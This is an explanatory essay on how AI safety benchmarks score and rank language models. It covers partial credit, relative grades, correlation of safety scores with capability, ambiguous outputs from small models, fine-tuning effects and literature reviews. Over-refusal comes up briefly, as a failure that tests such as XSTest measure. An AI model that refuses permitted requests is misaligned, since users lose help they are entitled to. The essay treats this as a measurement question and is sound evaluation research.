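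The rule for partial credit can also change a ranking. HELM Safety keeps the judges' intermediate ratings when it scores the Anthropic Red Team prompts, as Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* explains. QCRI's *Anthropic Red Team*, a test on another evaluation platform, counts a response as safe only if it gets the top rating. Suppose one model gets 1 on 90 responses and 0 on 10, while another gets 1 on 85 and 0.5 on 15. The second model has the higher average rating (0.925 to 0.90), but the first has the higher share of top ratings (90% to 85%). The average is the better guide here because a 0 on QCRI's scale means an extremely offensive or dangerous response, while a 0.5 means slightly toxic content that poses no harm.

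Stanford AIMS classes both the Anthropic Red Team test and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the models well. Kaiyom and colleagues noticed signs of saturation in 2024, and warned that even the best models on their leaderboard were very likely to behave unsafely at times. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and its Stanford team plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards, so harder tests may not be coming.

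### Grades and combined scores

AILuminate's grades are at least partly relative. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* explains that a grade of Very Good means a system did somewhat better than a reference system. Three systems earned that grade in the release, and none earned Excellent.

A relative grade is easy to understand, but it can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives violating responses to 3% of prompts and the reference system to 4%. If MLCommons adopted a new reference with a rate of 2%, the model would go from better than the reference to worse. Grades from different years are comparable only if the reference and the prompts stay the same, or if MLCommons also publishes the violation rates.

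MLCommons publishes an overall grade and separate grades for each hazard in English and French. The separate grades are often more useful. For example, a company building a homework helper for children might accept a mediocre grade on intellectual property but not on sexual content.

Libra-Leaderboard goes furthest in mixing safety with other qualities. If $x$ is a model's safety score and $y$ its capability score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

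$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2}{2}}$$

The formula measures how close a model comes to a perfect score on both safety and capability, and penalizes one large shortfall more than two moderate ones. A model with 0.95 for safety and 0.55 for capability gets 0.68. A model with 0.73 for both gets 0.73, so it ranks higher even though its safety score is much lower. With a simple average, the first model would rank higher, with 0.75 against 0.73.

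Li and colleagues chose the formula to encourage balance between safety and capability, which is a sensible goal for a general assistant. But a developer can rise in the ranking by improving capability alone, so the combined score shouldn't be used as evidence of progress in safety.

### How much of a safety score is capability

A safety score can also depend on capability when nobody intends it to. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated this for dozens of models and benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

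They first put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table $B$, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then found the first principal component, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination:

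$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then calculated Spearman's correlation between this number and each safety benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
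| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

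The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability and the computing power used in training.

One of their examples is the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is the sum of calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more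 accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

Correlations can also differ between two versions of the same benchmark. BBQ's correlation was 76.8% when the text gave enough information to answer the question and −37.3% when it didn't. An overall accuracy score combines results from both versions.

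These results are from 2024, and the chat models tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The figures are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. The figure for TruthfulQA is clearly high, but for a benchmark near the threshold, the true correlation could be above or below it. The uncertainty is even greater because models from the same family aren't independent.

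### Should safety benchmarks be independent of capability?

In the published abstract, Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should prioritize metrics that don't correlate highly with scale. They also want creators of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and developers to claim safety progress only when safety improves more than capability gains alone would predict.

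A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. A car that recognizes pedestrians more reliably is both more capable and safer. A patient asking about drug interactions is better off with a model that knows the right answer, whether it learned that from safety research or a larger training run.

Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They say that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and tracks capability, larger models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. This is a good argument about where to direct research effort, but a much weaker reason for a hospital to ignore accuracy when choosing which model to buy. They also point out that greater capability can make a model both more truthful and more useful to a weapons maker, so a gain on one benchmark needn't lower the overall risk.

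Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test scored by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. WMDP's correlation with capability is −87.5%, so the two are hardly separable. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP hard to misuse because more capable models score worse on it, not because it measures something unrelated to capability.

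### Weak models that appear safe

Lack of capability can also raise a safety score. Shaik and colleagues tested 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five existing benchmarks designed for larger models. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 0.59 on AIR-Bench. Meta's much newer Llama 3.2 3B, with about 26 times as many parameters, scored 0.53.

GPT-2 Small rarely gave a harmful answer or a clear refusal. The judge rated 69% of its responses ambiguous, compared with 7% for Llama. Small models often produce incoherent or off-topic text, which scores 0.5 on the standard scale. The table shows how five of the models score under other rules, using the published shares of harmful, ambiguous and safe responses.

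| Model | Ambiguous = 0 | Ambiguous = 0.5 | Ambiguous = 1 | Ambiguous left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 Small ranks fifth of 26 models under the standard rule, but the same responses would rank it first if ambiguous ones counted as safe and twelfth if they counted as harmful. It scores higher than Llama whenever an ambiguous response is given a score above about 0.42.

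The right rule depends on the purpose. GPT-2 Small is probably fairly harmless because it can't give a criminal much useful help, but that isn't evidence of safeguards that would survive training to make it more capable. Shaik and colleagues suggest reporting the share of ambiguous responses and multiplying the average score by the share that aren't ambiguous. This adjustment moves GPT-2 Small down to 19th. It is a useful warning sign, but it would also penalize a capable model for harmless answers that the judge marks as ambiguous.

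Rankings also differed between suites. OLMo 2 1B came fourth on AIR-Bench and 24th on SALAD-Bench, another broad set of harmful prompts. Some of that difference may come from how Shaik and colleagues converted SALAD-Bench's results. Its judge gives a probability that a response is unsafe, and they sorted these probabilities into three categories using different cut-offs for each model, so the same probability could count as safe for one model and ambiguous for another.

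In a comparison of 16 models, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench depending on the rule for ambiguous responses, but by only 0.75 on SimpleSafetyTests. The short, blunt prompts in SimpleSafetyTests left only 6% of responses ambiguous, compared with 55% on HarmBench. Model size had almost no correlation with the average safety score (0.10), so the unstable rankings aren't simply a result of smaller models scoring higher. The instability is mostly confined to small models, since those with 7 billion parameters or more had far fewer ambiguous responses on AIR-Bench.

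Suites can also rank models differently because their prompts differ. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts in five safety datasets by meaning. One dataset concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Typical prompts in those two were over 700 characters long, while the medians in the other three, including AILuminate, were between 55 and 136. The analysis didn't test any models, but these differences are a good reason not to expect identical rankings.

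### Safety scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments avoid one weakness of the correlations because researchers can start from a single model and vary only its further training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used this approach in June 2026. They argue that a safety score means little unless the evaluator also checks that fine-tuning achieved its purpose.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four combinations of settings and five rounds of training, which gave 400 versions to test. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check: school mathematics, science questions with reasoning, multiple-choice science and yes-or-no reading questions. For these, they selected the most accurate version of each model, since a practitioner would probably use that one, and measured how often it gave harmful responses.

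The smaller of the two Qwen models gave harmful responses to 27% of the safety prompts before fine-tuning, according to Llama Guard. The rate was 49% after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions and 5% after fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions. The model became more accurate at both tasks. Neither figure is good evidence about safety, because both kinds of training tended to produce the one-letter or one-word responses that Llama Guard misclassifies. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of the responses alongside every safety score.

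They also tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. It adjusts the changes made in fine-tuning, using the difference between the model before and after safety training. Each figure in the table comes from the most accurate version the method produced.

| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary and SafeLoRA | Harmful responses, ordinary and SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 72.8% and 79.1% | 8.5% and 6.9% |
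| Llama 1B, science | 55.4% and 47.4% | 10.8% and 8.3% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1% and 69.9% | 3.6% and 6.7% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% and 75.9% | 5.7% and 9.7% |

SafeLoRA was better on both measures in the first row and worse on both in the last two. In the second row, it made the model safer but lowered accuracy by eight points. The first row alone would support recommending the method, and reporting only harmful responses would hide the loss of accuracy in the second.

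The choice of safety prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the larger Llama model was much less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a benchmark that used only prompts with clearly harmful intent. These results cover only small models and one kind of fine-tuning, but they show that the claim "fine-tuning makes models less safe" is too broad.

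### Comparing companies' system cards

When companies choose their own tests, their figures are usually not comparable. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety benchmarks. On their own leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. But if Google had reported only Gemini's score on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.97, and Anthropic only Claude's score on HarmBench, 0.92, Gemini would have looked safer.

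The companies also define their measures differently. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports refusal rates, while OpenAI graded GPT-5's responses against its own policy. A response that declines part of a request and helps with the rest might not count as a refusal in Anthropic's figures but could count as safe in OpenAI's. Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for presenting a high score on the easier version of BBQ as a safety result, when the benchmark's creators included that version only for contrast.

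Over-refusal rates from different companies are also hard to compare. Comparing a company's successive models is more useful, provided the company keeps the test fixed. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. This came closer to a fair comparison between companies because every model in a given test got the same questions and was graded the same way, although each company chose which tests to run.

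## What reviews of the literature find

Individual examples don't show how common misleading comparisons are. Several researchers have read hundreds of benchmark papers and recorded how each one defines and scores what it tests. Their figures suggest that the conditions for misleading comparisons are widespread, although the researchers didn't count the misleading comparisons.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

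In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) searched a preprint archive and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They looked for papers that mentioned "benchmark" along with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They coded the benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160, and then coded another 50 to make sure. A second author checked each benchmark's coding.

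| Feature of the benchmark | Number | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests only single exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an outside framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
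| Justifies those levels | 14 | 7% |

A pass-or-fail rate, like a chance constraint, doesn't measure how bad each failure is, so it wouldn't show that GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were milder than o3's. The 81% figure is less worrying. Car crash tests also cover known kinds of collision, and they are still useful if buyers understand what the tests leave out. However, only about a third of the benchmarks include that information.

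Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find what kinds of benchmark exist, but a weaker way to measure how common each kind is. The coding also involves judgement. For example, Yu and colleagues class XSTest, the over-refusal test, as pass-or-fail, although its creators sort responses into full refusal, partial refusal and compliance. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. The exact percentages may be off, but only a great many coding errors would change the conclusion that few benchmarks grade severity.

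### A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are said to measure. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to screen out unsuitable papers, which left 522, and 29 experts selected and coded 445 of those.

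The review found that 78.2% of the benchmarks define what they test, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offer evidence that they measure what they are meant to. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

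Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning and coding, and only 8.1%, or about 36, concern alignment. Bean and colleagues say that alignment benchmarks often target contested concepts such as harmlessness, so the figure for how many benchmarks use agreed definitions may be too high for safety benchmarks. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

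Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers as a check. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means they would agree about 76% of the time. That is enough agreement to show that statistical testing is uncommon, but small differences between the percentages mean little.

The two reviews seem to disagree about uncertainty because they counted different things. Yu and colleagues report that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge it, most of them in a disclaimer. Bean and colleagues counted only benchmarks that calculated uncertainty or ran a test.

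Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, addresses mismatched scores more directly by cataloguing how 195 safety benchmarks define their metrics. Among metrics labelled as attack success, some count every successful jailbreak, some count each strategy once, and others grade the severity of the result. Refusal metrics also differ, with one benchmark rewarding refusal of harmful requests and another penalizing refusal of harmless ones. Solanke gives examples and acknowledges that a full count of such conflicts would strengthen the case. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks sharing a safety concept often rank models quite differently.

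### Which safety limits researchers work on

Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually state their safety limit mathematically, which makes it easier to count how many use each limit. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 47 representative algorithms under its seven formulations. The table gives the number of algorithms by formulation and publication date, and how many are in a shared software library.

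| Formulation | Algorithms | In a shared library | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost limit | 23 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Limit on average number of unsafe states | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance constraint | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Averaged per-step limit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Almost-sure limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Per-step limit, constant threshold | 8 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
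| Per-step limit, changing threshold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Almost half of the algorithms target the average-cost limit. Wachi and colleagues say that the main libraries, such as OmniSafe and SafePO, mostly implement average-cost and almost-sure methods. In their table, the libraries contain none of the 22 algorithms for the other five formulations, although more than half of those algorithms have code published by their developers. The list covers only representative work and ends in 2023.

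### Whether shared software steers research

Anyone who develops a new method has to compare it with existing ones. A library offers more than a dozen average-cost methods that are ready to run, but comparing against a chance-constraint method means adapting another team's code or writing it from scratch. The easier comparison favours methods that do well on average cost, and if those methods are added to the library, the next researcher has even more reason to use the same test. Wachi and colleagues advise readers that using a library is currently the easiest option.

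There is some evidence of this kind of pressure. Tomilin and colleagues say they evaluate methods on average cost in CRAX because that setting is popular, even though the software could support other limits. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in language processing, a neighbouring field. Several described choosing methods partly because the available software made them easy to implement. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) argues that machine learning has invested so much in its main software that it is very hard to switch. *Making Intelligence* (2022) adds that a benchmark can discourage work on some kinds of model, which then do badly on similar benchmarks because nobody has improved them.

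Some researchers resist this pressure, though. *SB-TRPO* (2025) presents a method that aims for safety in every episode. Its experiments use SafePO's default settings but set the competing methods' cost budget to zero and report a probability of safety alongside the usual scores. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a per-step method on Safety-Gymnasium, but notes that the benchmark is designed for average-cost budgets and treats the results as a test of how far the two approaches agree.

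The dates in Wachi and colleagues' list only partly fit the steering explanation. Average-cost methods account for one of the eight algorithms from before 2019, the year Safety Gym came out, and 15 of the 21 from 2019 to 2021. But they account for only seven of the 18 later algorithms, from a period when shared libraries were becoming more complete. These numbers are small and depend on which papers Wachi and colleagues chose.

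Average cost may also be popular for a simpler reason. Wachi and colleagues point out that it has the same mathematical form as average reward, so researchers can reuse much of the existing theory. Libraries may simply include the methods that were already popular. None of these works shows that shared software caused researchers to concentrate on average cost. A study might test this by tracking whether research on chance constraints increased after a major library added methods for them.

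There is also little evidence of wider effects. An interviewee in Gururaja and colleagues' study recalled that DARPA, a US defence research agency, used to fund speculative ideas but began demanding yearly metrics under a director who took over in 2001. This is one person's memory of a different field. A web summary of the 445-benchmark review, *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), notes that the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". XSTest contributed to Meta's decision to withdraw a system prompt, but in that case the benchmark had exposed a real fault. None of these accounts links a changed belief, grant or law to a comparison between mismatched definitions.

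### Weighting failures by how often requests occur

A benchmark may test 100 prompts about self-harm and 100 about sexual content, although users ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

$$\text{weighted failure rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of requests in the category}$$

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, and the shares of requests come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot.

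The table in the main text contains a mistake. It lists 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but applying the formula to the other figures in those rows gives about 0.0015 and 0.009. The full results in an appendix explain the discrepancy. The main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and final results, but not their shares of requests. With the appendix's pairings, the figures are consistent:

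| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 0.0115 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 0.0012 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.00007 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.00001 |

Sexual content therefore ranks first, rather than violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues' main point still holds, because the highest weighted rate is about 1,000 times the lowest, while the unweighted failure rates differ by a factor of only nine.

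The order of the categories depends heavily on which conversations the weights come from. WildChat's chatbot didn't require an account, and the WildChat paper says this anonymity may have attracted more toxic conversations. The paper also reports that a classifier flagged only 0.02% of Open Assistant, a collection of conversations by volunteers, for sexual content and 0.06% for violence. With those weights, violence would have about twice the weighted failure rate of sexual content.

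Yu and colleagues say that their correction preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, because the correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus refused more prompts than the small Llama 3 model in three of the four categories, but fewer about sexual content (0.688 against 0.802). The four weighted failure rates add up to 0.020 for Opus and 0.014 for Llama, so Llama looks safer. With Open Assistant's weights, Opus looks safer, at 0.00020 against 0.00026. Because the ranking can depend on the weights, a company that wants to use this method needs data on its own users.

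The formula also counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, although *AIR-Bench 2024* acknowledges that refusing everything may not be ideal. It also leaves out severity. Self-harm has the lowest weighted rate in the table, but it would be the greatest concern if an average self-harm failure did more than about 1,000 times as much harm as an average failure involving sexual content.

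Yu and colleagues add severity in a second example, which estimates the annual copyright liability of a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply a model's failure rate by the frequency of relevant requests, the chance of legal action and the size of a court award to get roughly $10,000. The award they use, $31,591, is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a typical case and gives little weight to rare, enormous awards. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected liability is over $100,000. They describe the estimate as illustrative, and using the method for a real decision would first require replacing the award figure.

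Weighting by use can also produce a figure that doesn't answer the reader's question. In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from chatbots' responses to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. Their estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimates differ because Yu and colleagues assume that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. A public health agency deciding where to act first should look at the total potential harm, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should look at the failure rates.

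### What better reporting would cost

Both large reviews recommend that benchmark developers define what they measure, report uncertainty and explain how scores relate to real use. Yu and colleagues also want them to justify their severity levels. Some of this takes little effort. Vignola and colleagues, for example, need only one sentence to say that their limit applies to expected cost, not to every episode. More authors should do this, because it prevents a basic misreading.

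Confidence intervals also take little extra work, since evaluators can usually calculate them from results they already have. They matter even when a model gets a perfect score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00 on adult content, so Yu and colleagues' formula would give them a weighted failure rate of zero. But if a category had 40 prompts, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

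Other kinds of uncertainty take more resources to measure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) criticizes benchmarks for testing each prompt only once, because a model may refuse on one run and comply on the next. Running every prompt ten times takes about ten times as much computation. Severity levels require someone to decide how much worse one harm is than another, and experts may disagree.

Linking scores to how people use chatbots is the hardest part, because the companies that run the chatbots own the best data on what people ask. Yu and colleagues rate this as high effort and acknowledge that such demands could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. By their own assessment, *AIR-Bench 2024* fully meets seven of the 37 items on their full checklist and partly meets another 15.

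More measures can also make results harder to act on. If one method has the lower average cost and another has fewer bad episodes, an engineer who sees both results may still not know which to choose. Extra measures also make false findings more likely. If two methods are equally safe and a researcher compares them on ten independent measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Solanke observes that people choosing a benchmark often rely on its reputation and headline numbers, so they may never read the extra results.

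This is a good reason to be selective about adding measures, but not to leave out the definition. Evaluators can limit the confusion by choosing a main measure before the test, based on how people will use the system, and reporting the others as supporting evidence. They can also combine two requirements when both are essential. NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue, gives credit only when a model both withholds information from someone who shouldn't have it and provides information to someone who should. A model that scores 90% on each part could score as low as 80% on the two together, and a model that refuses everyone scores zero.
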